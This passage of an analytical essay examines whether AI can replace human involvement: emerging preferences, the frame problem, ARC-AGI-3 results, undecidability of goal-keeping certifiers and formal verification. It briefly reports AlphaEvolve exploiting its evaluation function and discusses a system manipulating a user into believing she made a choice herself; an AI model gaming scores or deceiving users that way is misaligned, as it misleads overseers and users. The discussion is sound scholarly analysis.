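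Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, trained language models to help people who cannot yet say what they want. In their example, a user asks for a personal essay in a "unique tone" but cannot say which tone until she has seen one version that seems too emotional and another that seems too distant. For training, they simulated users whose broad wishes branch into more specific ones. A simulated user can state a specific wish only after the model has asked about it or shown suitable options, and the model earns a reward for each wish it uncovers.

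In a study with 75 people, the trained model increased satisfaction and shortened the work, and participants said it seemed to anticipate what they wanted. Better systems can evidently reduce interaction, but the study doesn't show that they can eliminate it, because this model works partly by showing people options. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulation covers only how users discover wishes they are already disposed to have, not how they form new ones.

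In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by generating and scoring many variants. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months and kept refining their problem specifications as results came in. Some of the back-and-forth between people and AI systems, however, has little to do with goals that emerge during the work.

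In earlier trials, in-house experts usually started with a clear objective, such as fitting as many unit spheres as possible around another one. They still had to restate the problem repeatedly, partly because the system sometimes raised its score by exploiting the evaluation function. Bäuerle and colleagues describe this work as discovering and refining goals. But the experts already knew they wanted more spheres, so much of their trouble seems to have come from a practical limit of the system, since one that could infer the aim behind the score would need fewer corrections.

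### Hidden but fixed preferences

Perhaps the coffee shop user always preferred neighbourhood cafés and the images only helped her notice. Fourati and colleagues grant that this explains some revealed targets, but they think the objection is weaker when a vague aim becomes specific or when the standard itself changes. This reply is not enough on its own, because someone who believes in hidden preferences will deny that the standard changed.

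Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, defends a version of the objection. He argues that much of the evidence for constructed preferences reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute values and trade-offs. They may still have stable "inherent" preferences, even about things that do not exist yet, and these matter most when people experience the thing. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) replies that the notion of an inherent preference is unclear and that a constructed preference can also be stable. The complaint about clarity seems fair, because if anything a person comes to like counts as something she was always disposed to like, no experiment could show that a preference was new.

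Experiments can test whether choosing something changes how much people like it. In the usual design, people rate some items, choose between two of them and then rate them all again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall. But Izuma and Murayama warned in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (2013) that researchers were still using this design despite a serious flaw that Chen and Risen had pointed out in 2010. Say someone rates Lisbon and Porto equally and then chooses Lisbon. She may have slightly preferred Lisbon all along, but her first ratings were too imprecise to show it. Her second ratings will then tend to favour Lisbon even if her preference has not changed.

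Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoid this flaw, with 2,191 participants in total. They still found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, which is modest but hard to explain if preferences are fixed.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found no effect of choice on later preferences in a large experiment with lotteries and real money. They first asked each participant to choose between a lottery and an alternative, which they randomly made plainly better or worse to control whether the participant chose the lottery. Participants later chose between that lottery and a new one. Those who had chosen it before picked it about as often as those who had rejected it.

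*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that choices mainly change preferences that were vague to begin with, which would make these findings compatible. A lottery states its prizes and odds, whereas a photograph of a café leaves much more to interpretation. But the lottery experiment also used obvious choices without trade-offs, which may explain part of the difference.

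Liking Lisbon a little more after choosing it is not the same as adopting a new standard for holidays. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) comes closer to showing a change of standard. Its nine participants graded the outputs of a language model asked to extract names from text. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but discovered some of those criteria only by grading. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Two others at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

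*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) observed similar changes and asked how much of the change was genuine and how much was just a reaction to the particular outputs people saw. Someone who relaxes a rule because the system keeps breaking it may have learned what she really wants, or she may have lowered her expectations.

### Predicting the whole path

Fourati and colleagues see two problems with a more ambitious system that would predict how the user's target will change and go straight to the final one. Small errors would accumulate because each round affects the next, and some targets never settle, so in those cases there is no final target to predict.

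An appendix illustrates the difficulty with a simple model that has two possible targets, such as the coffee shop and the café. In each round the target switches with probability ε < 1/2, and nothing the system knows beforehand helps it predict a switch. Its best guess is always "no switch", which is right with probability 1 − ε. The chance of predicting all *T* rounds correctly is therefore at most (1 − ε)ᵀ, which falls exponentially as the number of rounds grows. With a 5 percent chance of switching and 100 rounds, this limit is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0059. More computing power would not help, because the information needed to predict the switches does not exist yet.

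The calculation is correct, but the system only needs to predict which target the user ends up with, not every round. Even in this model, the chance of predicting that target correctly never falls below one half, though after 100 rounds it is barely higher.

A system can do much better if the user's targets tend to settle. Suppose the user starts with the coffee shop, has a 5 percent chance of switching to the café in each round, and never switches back. After 100 rounds, the probability that she wants the café is more than 99 percent. The system can then confidently offer her the café, even though it had at most a 5 percent chance of predicting her exact path, because it could not tell when she would switch. Fourati and colleagues grant that a system could know the probabilities of different paths, and claim only that it cannot predict some paths exactly.

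Often the system does not need to find the user's exact target, because she would be happy with any of a dozen images. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people often settle for good enough. Fourati and colleagues cite this in support of target emergence, since people adjust their standard as they learn what is possible. But if the first draft meets the user's standard, she has little reason to continue. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who received an idea from a model in one go had better-rated ideas than people who worked without AI. They felt less ownership than participants who led the process themselves. That is a reason people should be involved, but it does not show that the task required them.

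Fourati and colleagues also argue that a correct prediction may fail. If the system suggests the café at once, the user may reject it because she has not made the comparisons that would have led her to want it. This is plausible, and there is some evidence that choosing for oneself matters. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment in which people rated holiday destinations more highly after choosing them, and still did so three years later, but only if they had made the choice themselves rather than followed a computer's instruction. It does not follow that they would have turned down a good destination that someone else picked, since people are often delighted by presents they would never have thought to ask for.

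### Persuading the person

The system could also present the café along with a convincing explanation of why the user should want it. Fourati and colleagues reply that if the explanation changes what she values, it has helped to form her target, so the joint work still happens but is "compressed into a single persuasive exchange".

This reply preserves the claim that people must take part, but it leaves them very little to do. If reading one message and agreeing with it counts as participation, a program could write the housing rule and a persuasive memo, and the councillors would only have to read the memo and approve the rule. The emergence argument alone does not establish that they have a right to a larger role.

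A system may also be able to persuade a user without a good explanation. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* recounts an experiment in which people chose a favourite jam, the experimenters secretly switched it, and the participants then justified a choice they had not made. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe studies in which people came to like items more after experimenters misled them into thinking they had chosen those items. A system might therefore win the user's endorsement by making her falsely believe she had found the café herself. This may well work, but the objection to it is moral. Fourati and colleagues would call it manipulation because it undermines her ability to recognise and contest the influence.

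AI drafts that help people find out what they want also influence what they end up wanting, and this influence can matter even when it isn't deceptive. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people who relied heavily on AI drafts wrote less diverse stories. Fourati and colleagues warn of "target collapse", in which a system's suggestions narrow people's aims too early and lead different users toward similar ones. Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should measure and govern this influence instead of treating preferences as fixed.

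### What is true by definition and what needs evidence

Part of the emergence argument is conceptual. Fourati and colleagues limit it to targets that depend on a person's own continuing evaluation. If success means that this person comes to endorse the result through the work, then by definition nobody can succeed without her. This is a limit in principle, but it also applies to human helpers, such as an architect, who cannot form a client's wishes without the client.

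Whether a task is of this kind is an empirical question about people. Fourati and colleagues suggest checking whether people who start with similar targets end up with different ones after seeing different but equally plausible series of proposals. If people's preferences were fixed all along, the choice and order of proposals should make little difference to their final targets. The researchers caution that ordinary changes of mind can look much the same, so no single result would settle the question.

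A simpler experiment might be more useful for deciding whether to automate a task. Researchers could show some people the predicted final result immediately and let others explore alternatives first. If both groups were equally willing to accept the result, and equally satisfied with it months later, people could skip the exploration for that task, even if exploring would have changed their goals along the way.

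## Situations that cannot be listed in advance

Even a housing office that has settled its goals cannot foresee every case. Its rules may cover applicants with no fixed address, but probably not an applicant who lives on a boat and moors in a different town each month. Researchers who tried to write down everything a machine needs to know ran into this problem in the 1960s. Some theorists now argue that no algorithm can overcome it, because the real world always contains possibilities nobody has described.

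### Three problems from logic

Early AI researchers often described the world to a program in sentences of formal logic. The program deduced the effects of an action from those sentences, so it could not use any fact they did not state or imply.

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is how to state what an action leaves unchanged. Suppose a robot looks after an empty flat with a door, a lamp and a heater. Its six actions are opening and closing the door and switching the lamp and the heater on and off. Each action changes one thing, so the effects can be covered by six sentences like "if the robot opens the door, the door is open a moment later".

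That sentence implies nothing about the lamp, so the lamp could logically go out whenever the door opens. To rule this out, a programmer has to add a frame axiom, a sentence stating that opening the door leaves the lamp as it was. Each pair of an action and a property it does not affect needs its own axiom. Six actions and three properties make 18 pairs, of which six are effects, so the robot needs 12 frame axioms. With *m* actions, *n* properties and *k* changes per action, the number is *m*(*n* − *k*). A robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, where each action changes three properties, needs 300 sentences about what changes and 99,700 frame axioms.

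McCarthy's solution was to have the program assume that as few things change as possible. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1987 that this can fail. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a victim. We expect the gun to stay loaded and the victim to die. But a story in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim survives contains no more changes than the expected one, so the assumption cannot rule it out.

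Ray Reiter's solution was to write one axiom for each property instead of one for each pair. The door is open after an action if and only if the action opened it, or it was already open and the action did not close it:

Open(*t* + 1) ↔ OpenDoor(*t*) ∨ (Open(*t*) ∧ ¬CloseDoor(*t*))

For the larger robot, 1,000 such axioms replace 100,000 sentences. Using this and several other methods, logicians had largely solved the formal frame problem by the early 1990s, so the problem turned out to be a practical limit. Software tools now use a related idea to check programs with tens of millions of lines, by considering only the memory that each piece of code touches. But Reiter's axiom is correct only if its author has thought of everything that can open or close the door, and it is wrong if a draught the author didn't consider can blow the door shut.

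The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of an action. If the housing office gives flat 12 to an applicant called Ana, the direct effect is that she has the flat. Indirectly, flat 12 is no longer vacant, her old flat becomes vacant, and everyone behind her on the waiting list moves up a place. A program that assumes nothing else has changed will keep offering flat 12 to other people.

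A programmer can add a general rule that a flat with a tenant is not vacant, and the program can then deduce that any flat given to a tenant is no longer vacant. But general rules don't always determine what happens. Suppose another rule allows only one tenant per flat, and Ben still lives in flat 12. If the office tries to give the flat to Ana, the rule doesn't determine whether Ben has to leave or Ana has to wait.

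If the office cannot give Ana the flat until Ben leaves, an empty flat is a precondition of giving it to her. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action in the real world, because anyone can think of another to add. McCarthy's 1980 example was crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. The boat must not have a hole in it or be chained to a tree, and the river must not be frozen.

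Here too, McCarthy's answer was a default assumption. The program assumes the boat will work unless it has information to the contrary, so it can start rowing without first proving the river is not frozen. But it still has to recognise ice, or anything else that might stop the boat, as an obstacle. The default lets the program act on an incomplete list of obstacles, but it doesn't guarantee that the boat will get across.

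People don't have a complete list either. An experienced rower who has never thought about chains will still stop on seeing one, so the useful comparison between a person and a machine is how well each handles obstacles nobody mentioned.

### Relevance and skill

Philosophers broadened the frame problem to ask how anyone can tell which of countless facts matter to what they are doing. A clerk who opens an applicant's file sees at once that a returned letter matters and that the colour of the paper clip does not. She cannot have checked every fact for relevance, because that would take as long as considering them all. A rule about relevance would not be enough either, because she would have to know when it applied, and a second rule for that would raise the same question.

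The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this problem against the logic-based AI of his time. He argued in 1972 that such AI was bound to fail because human thinking does not follow a logical pattern (Landgrebe and Smith, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, 2022). In his view, the logical form that people give their thoughts is only the end product of a small part of their mental activity. Drawing on Martin Heidegger, he held that people's bodies, habits and purposes already make some things stand out, so people do not start with neutral facts and then pick out the relevant ones. A learner driver may change gear according to a rule about speed, but an experienced driver hears the engine and changes gear without thinking of any rule.

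The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1958 that people know things they cannot state. A cyclist who begins to fall to the right steers to the right, along a curve that depends on the bicycle's speed and lean. Few cyclists could state this rule, and reading it would not teach anyone to ride. If much of what experts know is like this, engineers cannot get a complete list of situations by interviewing them.

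Dreyfus was largely right about logic-based AI, and Landgrebe and Smith agree. But both arguments are about knowledge that somebody has to put into words. People learn to ride bicycles by practising, and neither argument shows that a machine could not learn the same way.

### Learning instead of listing

Today's AI systems learn from data, and nobody writes frame axioms for them. A language model trained on a vast amount of text can name many preconditions for crossing a river that McCarthy left out. Machines can also learn physical skills. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) describes how a four-legged robot can learn a fast, steady gait from the forces its legs register against the ground. Much like Polanyi's cyclist, the robot can learn to keep its balance without anyone stating the rule for it.

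Some skills now carry over to new tasks. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2 could control robots even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's video, in which robots unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube. Companies choose what to put in their videos, so the video shows that the model can do such things, but not how often it fails.

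Machine learning has not eliminated the problem of unlisted situations. A model learns what is relevant from past cases and may misjudge a case unlike any of them. Its gaps are also harder to find than those in a written list of preconditions. An engineer can read such a list and notice that it does not mention ice. A trained network is a huge collection of numbers with no entry for ice to look up, so the engineer has to think of frozen rivers and then test the network on one. Some of the work of listing situations has therefore passed from the people who write programs to the people who test them.

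### The many uses of an engine block

Roli and colleagues believe that even machines that learn still face a limit in principle. Their argument is about affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to an agent with goals. For example, a step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry.

1. General intelligence requires an agent to find and use new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
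3. An algorithm works by deduction from a predefined stock of objects, properties and relations.
4. So an algorithm cannot discover a use that is not already implicit in that stock, and no algorithm can have general intelligence.

The main example is an engine block. It is designed to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight. Its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack a coconut. Someone who knows only that it makes a good paperweight cannot deduce that it will open coconuts, because a paperweight needs no sharp corners.

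They then imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only this paperweight. By moving at random, the robot might discover that the paperweight is hard and sharp, or it might just push the paperweight to the left. It has no way to tell which of these outcomes is progress. They argue that if the solution takes several steps and only the last brings a reward, the robot can reach it only by luck.

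They accept that a program could work out how to crack a coconut on an engine block from three pieces of information: the block has hard, sharp corners; hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them; and coconuts are breakable. They argue that this isn't discovery, because someone has supplied the answer in advance. But none of the three is a use of an engine block. A system could learn about hardness from hammers and pavements, then apply what it learned to an engine block and a coconut, even if nobody had ever considered the two together. Being unable to list every use of an object doesn't prevent someone from finding one when they need it, just as people can produce new English sentences without being able to list them all.

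Roli and colleagues would answer that nobody can specify the relevant properties in advance, any more than the uses. They compare a computer program to a world of Lego bricks, where a vast number of combinations can be built, all from known parts. If sticky tape and a cutter are added, there is no longer a definite list of parts. They also consider the objection that deep learning systems form new categories from data, and reply that these categories are still implicit in the algorithm and the training, and that designers chose the measure of success.

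This reply depends on a very broad sense of "implicit". If a robot's camera, motors and learning rule already contain every concept it could acquire, then a newborn's eyes, hands and brain presumably do too. If the robot's parts do not contain them all, it may acquire a concept that its designers never had. Its observations also come from outside the program, and nobody could deduce from the code alone that a particular coconut will split.

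Roli and colleagues also conclude that some behaviour of organisms is not computable at all, which needs a different kind of argument. Turing could prove that no algorithm solves the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, because he could define exactly what a solution would have to do. If the uses of an engine block form no well-defined set, a proof of that kind lacks the exact definition it needs.

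They also mention an objection they call "quite serious", that observation may not be enough to tell real agency from a sophisticated imitation. In that case, they note, the argument might have no practical importance. They answer that their account of agency explains more about living things than an algorithmic account does. That may well be true, but the housing office only needs to know whether the program can deal with the applicant on the boat.

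### Algorithms as mimics

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, develops the point about agency separately. Jaeger's case rests on three differences between organisms and algorithms.

1. An organism makes and maintains itself, so it has a goal of its own, which is to stay alive. An algorithm gets its goals from people.
2. In an organism, the processes that carry instructions also build the body. Software is separate from the hardware it runs on, and did not make it.
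3. An organism lives in a "large world", where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading. An algorithm exists in a "small world" of explicit, well-defined data.

Jaeger concludes that algorithms can imitate agency but not have it, and that they cannot compete with people when a problem is ill-defined or calls for a new point of view. The reason is that a program needs a definite set of options to search for a solution. Defining that set requires finding out which aspects of the situation matter, which is another search that needs its own set of options, and so on. Jaeger points out that even a bacterium avoids this regress, because evolution has given it mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins.

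The bacterium is an awkward example for this argument because it does not work out what is relevant. Natural selection shaped its responses over many generations, much as training adjusts a system over many trials until it responds to what matters. Jaeger can reply that people choose what the training rewards, whereas nobody told the bacterium to stay alive. But the origin of a goal does not determine how well a system can pursue it. A locksmith who opens a stranger's front door is working toward somebody else's goal and still has to notice what is unusual about the lock.

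It is also doubtful that every algorithm exists in a small world. Jaeger writes that an algorithm has access to its whole world. This is true of a chess program, but a robot facing a closed cupboard has no data about what is inside. The fixed format of the robot's data, such as a grid of pixels, does not make the contents of the cupboard well-defined.

Jaeger draws a more cautious conclusion about machines than Roli and colleagues do, calling general intelligence "extremely unlikely" within current methods and accepting that algorithms can outperform people at particular tasks. So even if machines are only mimics, the argument does not show which tasks a good enough mimic would fail. Only the claim about ill-defined problems yields a testable prediction.

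### Models of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith reach the strongest conclusion, arguing that nobody will ever build a machine with general intelligence, not even one at the level of a crow.

1. Artificial general intelligence would have to be at least comparable to human intelligence.
2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
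4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that we cannot use mathematics to predict from the laws of physics what systems as complex as brains will do, and that overcoming this would take a bigger discovery than the differential calculus. They do not claim that brains break those laws. The second edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), keeps the core argument and applies it to large language models such as ChatGPT.

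The argument depends most on its second premise, which is also the easiest to doubt. Landgrebe and Smith consider other routes to general intelligence and reject them. But by their own definition, a machine would count as generally intelligent if it coped with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do, even if it didn't work like a brain. The third premise has a similar weakness. Perhaps nobody can predict what a particular clerk will write next Tuesday, but neither a program nor a second clerk has to predict that in order to write letters to applicants.

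They compare general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion by any mechanism, but their argument about complex systems rules out only one way to build general intelligence, which is to model the brain and run the model. To show that no machine can have general intelligence, they would have to show that every other method fails as well.

### A test with unfamiliar games

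The AI benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests how well AI systems cope with the unfamiliar by having them play games without being told the rules. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a set of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player is not told which patches of colour are objects, what the actions do or how to win. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that AI systems cannot memorize them (ARC Prize, 2026). People can solve every game, and a system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are new to the game.

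The best frontier model scored 0.51 percent when ARC-AGI-3 launched and, as Zeng and colleagues report, 7.78 percent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only its own notes. It scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For models released in November, ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 97.72 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100 percent for GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 Astra needed an adapter for its perfect score, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

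Not all models improved. ARC Prize also lists a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, which in November scored 81.7 percent on the previous benchmark, whose puzzles involve no interaction, but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Six months after every frontier model scored near zero in March, one could no longer take those scores as a sign of a limit in principle.

Part of the early failure came from how people used the models. Zeng and colleagues had existing models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program's predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33 to 95.35 percent without changing the model. They reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result, which inflates the second figure slightly but hardly accounts for a sevenfold increase.

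GPT-6 Astra also built models of the games. It wrote notes in its own shorthand for object positions, mechanism lengths and the order of planned moves. In a separate trial that let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, added rules for combat and for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what it observed. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels.

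These results count against the coconut argument. The games give few signs of progress, and nobody told the machine which categories mattered in each one. By Roli and colleagues' reasoning, it should have had to rely on luck, but a player relying on luck would not have needed fewer actions than most people, as the machine did. Roli and colleagues could reply that ideas such as "maze" and "patrol" were implicit in the training data, which is no doubt true, but the human players also knew about mazes before they started.

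Jaeger's prediction about ill-defined problems also looks too strong, at least for problems that are ill-defined only to the player. The results are weaker evidence about Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion, because doing well at these games is not the same as having general intelligence.

### Closed games and open worlds

The test's games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they do not represent the world's complexity and open-endedness. ARC Prize argued earlier, in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, that the games make the same demands as real tasks, including novelty, ambiguity and adaptation. Both statements can be true, because a game can require a player to adapt to something new without containing everything that might be new outside it.

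Unlike a clerk, the player of a game receives a complete list of legal moves and never has to think of others. A clerk handling the application from the boat might telephone a harbour master, although no procedure mentions harbour masters. The game's code also contains every precondition for a move, whereas nobody has written down everything that can stop a rowboat from working.

The games also differ from the office's work in their goals. Each game has a goal that its designers chose and the player must find, although ARC Prize describes the games as rewarding the ability to set one's own goals when the objective is unclear. The office's question of whether someone on a boat counts as homeless may have no answer until somebody with the authority to settle it does so.

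In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, called the result impressive but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks", and better performance where answers can be verified. The forecast is reasonable, but it is about present systems and gives no reason to think the problems would be permanent.

The housing office could learn more from its own strange cases than from any game. It could take past applications that puzzled its staff, remove the outcomes, and give them to the program and to clerks who have not seen them, with the same freedom to make enquiries. It should compare their decisions and check whether they noticed that the rules did not cover the case. The test would still use only past applications, and next year's may be strange in other ways, for the clerks as much as for the program.

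## Questions that no algorithm can always answer

If the housing office cannot test its program on every strange case, it might try to prove in advance that the program will always behave as it should. Since the 1930s, logicians have known that some classes of questions about programs are undecidable, meaning no single algorithm answers every question in the class correctly. This is a strict limit on what machines can do even in principle, but it rules out much less than people often suppose.

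### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that counts down from ten soon stops, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number never does. The halting problem is to find an algorithm that determines, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Running the program is not enough, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day. In modern terms, Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists.

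1. Suppose there is such an algorithm, H. For any program and input, H outputs either "stops" or "runs forever", and it is always right.
2. Use H to write another program, D, whose input is the text of a program. D uses H to find out whether that program would stop on its own text. If H outputs "stops", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "stops" for this case, D runs forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

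The proof doesn't depend on how H works, so a more sophisticated H would fail too. But it produces only one program that a given H gets wrong. An engineer could patch H to handle that program correctly, and the same steps would then produce another program that the patched H gets wrong.

Strictly speaking, the theorem is about computers with unlimited memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, so a program still running with no new input after 2ⁿ steps has repeated a state and will never stop. Running a program for that long is rarely practical, because even 300 bits give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

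In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed that the problem extends far beyond halting. Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it has such a property, for example whether it would ever print an eviction letter. An algorithm can count the lines in a program, because the line count depends only on the program's text.

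No algorithm can always predict whether a program will print an eviction letter, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. For any program P and any input *x*, we can write a new program that runs P on *x* and then prints an eviction letter, whatever application it receives. The new program prints the letter only if P stops, so an algorithm that could predict the letter could also determine whether P stops. Logicians call this kind of argument a reduction.

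### Will a system keep its goal forever?

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reduction to show that no algorithm can always tell in advance whether an autonomous system will keep its goal. The proof concerns systems that follow fixed rules and have no limit on memory or running time, and it defines a goal as a rule for choosing actions. Goal G₀ prescribes action 0, goal G₁ prescribes action 1, and the people in charge have authorized only G₀.

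For each program P and input *x*, one can construct a system that starts with G₀ and simulates P on *x* in the background, one instruction at a time. After each instruction, it checks whether P has stopped. If P has stopped, the system switches permanently to G₁. Otherwise it continues with G₀. Because the system simulates only one instruction per step, it keeps acting even if P runs forever.

A housing program built this way might rank applicants by need every morning and simulate one instruction of P every night. If P ever stopped, the program would rank applicants by surname from then on. It keeps its goal forever if and only if P never stops:

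Safe(S) ⇔ P runs forever on *x*

Suppose a certifier could always determine whether such a system keeps its goal. Anyone could then find out whether P stops by building the corresponding system, running the certifier on it and reversing the answer. That would solve the halting problem, so no such certifier exists.

Rice's theorem covers only properties of what a program computes from its input, and keeping a goal may not be such a property. Li and colleagues point out that using the theorem instead of this construction would require showing that it is one for the goal in question, which their own proof does not require.

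Several certifiers working together would do no better than one, because a group of programs that follows a fixed procedure amounts to one larger program. Adding a person would help only if that person could do something no computer can, which Li and colleagues acknowledge would take a separate argument. Their broader thesis is that AI systems that serve people need human judgment, but this theorem does not support it, since nothing in the proof suggests that a human certifier would succeed. They base the thesis instead on the question of who may authorize a goal and, in a separate result, on what can be established from a system's own record.

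### What remains possible

The proof rules out a certifier that can check every system of this kind, always finishes, never makes a mistake, and covers an unlimited future. Dropping any one of these requirements may make a certifier possible. For example, simulating a system for a million steps shows whether it keeps its goal for that long.

Designers can also restrict the class of systems. If every loop in a program runs a fixed number of times, the program will always stop. A language that allows only such loops can't express every program, but it is enough for adding up points and sorting a list.

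A certifier may also return "unknown". Suppose the housing program stores its goal in one place, and a checker searches the code for any instruction that could change it. The checker certifies the program if it finds none and returns "unknown" otherwise. It always finishes and never certifies a program that will switch goals, but it also returns "unknown" for some harmless programs, including one that would switch goals only if P stopped, when P actually runs forever.

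The office can accept a check that sometimes returns "unknown", because it needs only one good program and doesn't have to judge all possible ones. It can ask suppliers to write programs that are easy to check, and reject any that come back "unknown". This works less well for a large neural network, which has no labelled place where its goal is stored, so for now the check may usually return "unknown".

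### Proofs about real software

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. It used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code for other programs to use. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), this took a few weeks.

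*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner, the company Theorem, turned the libraries' existing fuzz harnesses into theorems. A fuzz harness is a small test program that feeds a library random data to see whether it crashes. Each theorem states that for every input under 64 MB, the program finishes normally, without a memory error or a failed check. Claude wrote each proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and a separate proof checker called Rocq verified it. If Claude found a bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the new version.

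The project produced proofs for 239 harnesses and uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which only an input of tens of megabytes would trigger. Testing every input under 64 MB is infeasible because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Each proof covers all of them and also establishes that the program stops on every one, so Claude answered, in 239 cases, a question that no algorithm can answer for all programs. Anthropic also published specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, and for those the answer is still "unknown".

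The proofs are correct, but they cover only what the specifications state. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data in chunks. Its harness opens a block of data, reads from it once and closes it. The proof shows that this sequence never goes wrong, but it does not cover a second read, which can fail because the library limits each read to the size of the whole block instead of the part that is left. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte block and then asks for another 40, only 24 remain, so the library reads 16 bytes past the end of the block.

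The specifications also describe only a model of one type of processor running one thread at a time, and a real computer may differ from that model. They generally do not require the library's output to be correct unless the harness tests for it, for example by checking that a compressed file decompresses to the original.

Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that can turn their input into any permitted series of calls to a library, so that a proof would cover every program that uses the library properly. They have written such harnesses for 29 libraries. The proofs will be harder, because a series of calls can be arbitrarily long. They think the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove, rather than proving it.

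A richer specification can cover unlimited running time. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel that supports several processors and can recover from power failures. They proved that the kernel never violates its own internal rules, however long it runs and however often the power fails. In the process, they found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal description of the processor that the proof relied on.

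Kaashoek and Zeldovich also proved that if a user types the command "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of several listed errors. The theorem does not require the system to print anything, so a computer that never printed would also satisfy it. They had to run the system to confirm that it does print. Their theorems also do not rule out one process leaking data to another.

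Mathematicians face the same gap between a proof and its specification. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The statement is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, though it looks right at first glance. Lean will reject any attempted proof of it, but cannot detect that the author meant something else. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

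The housing office could reasonably ask for a proof that its program never gives one flat to two households. A proof that flats go to the people in greatest need would first require a precise definition of need, and if that definition were poor, the program could satisfy it and still give flats to people who needed them less.

### Gödel's theorems and the human mathematician

Rocq and Lean each work within a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules that a machine can apply. Such a system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which Lucas and Penrose relied on, is that any consistent and strong enough formal system leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved. By his second theorem, such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

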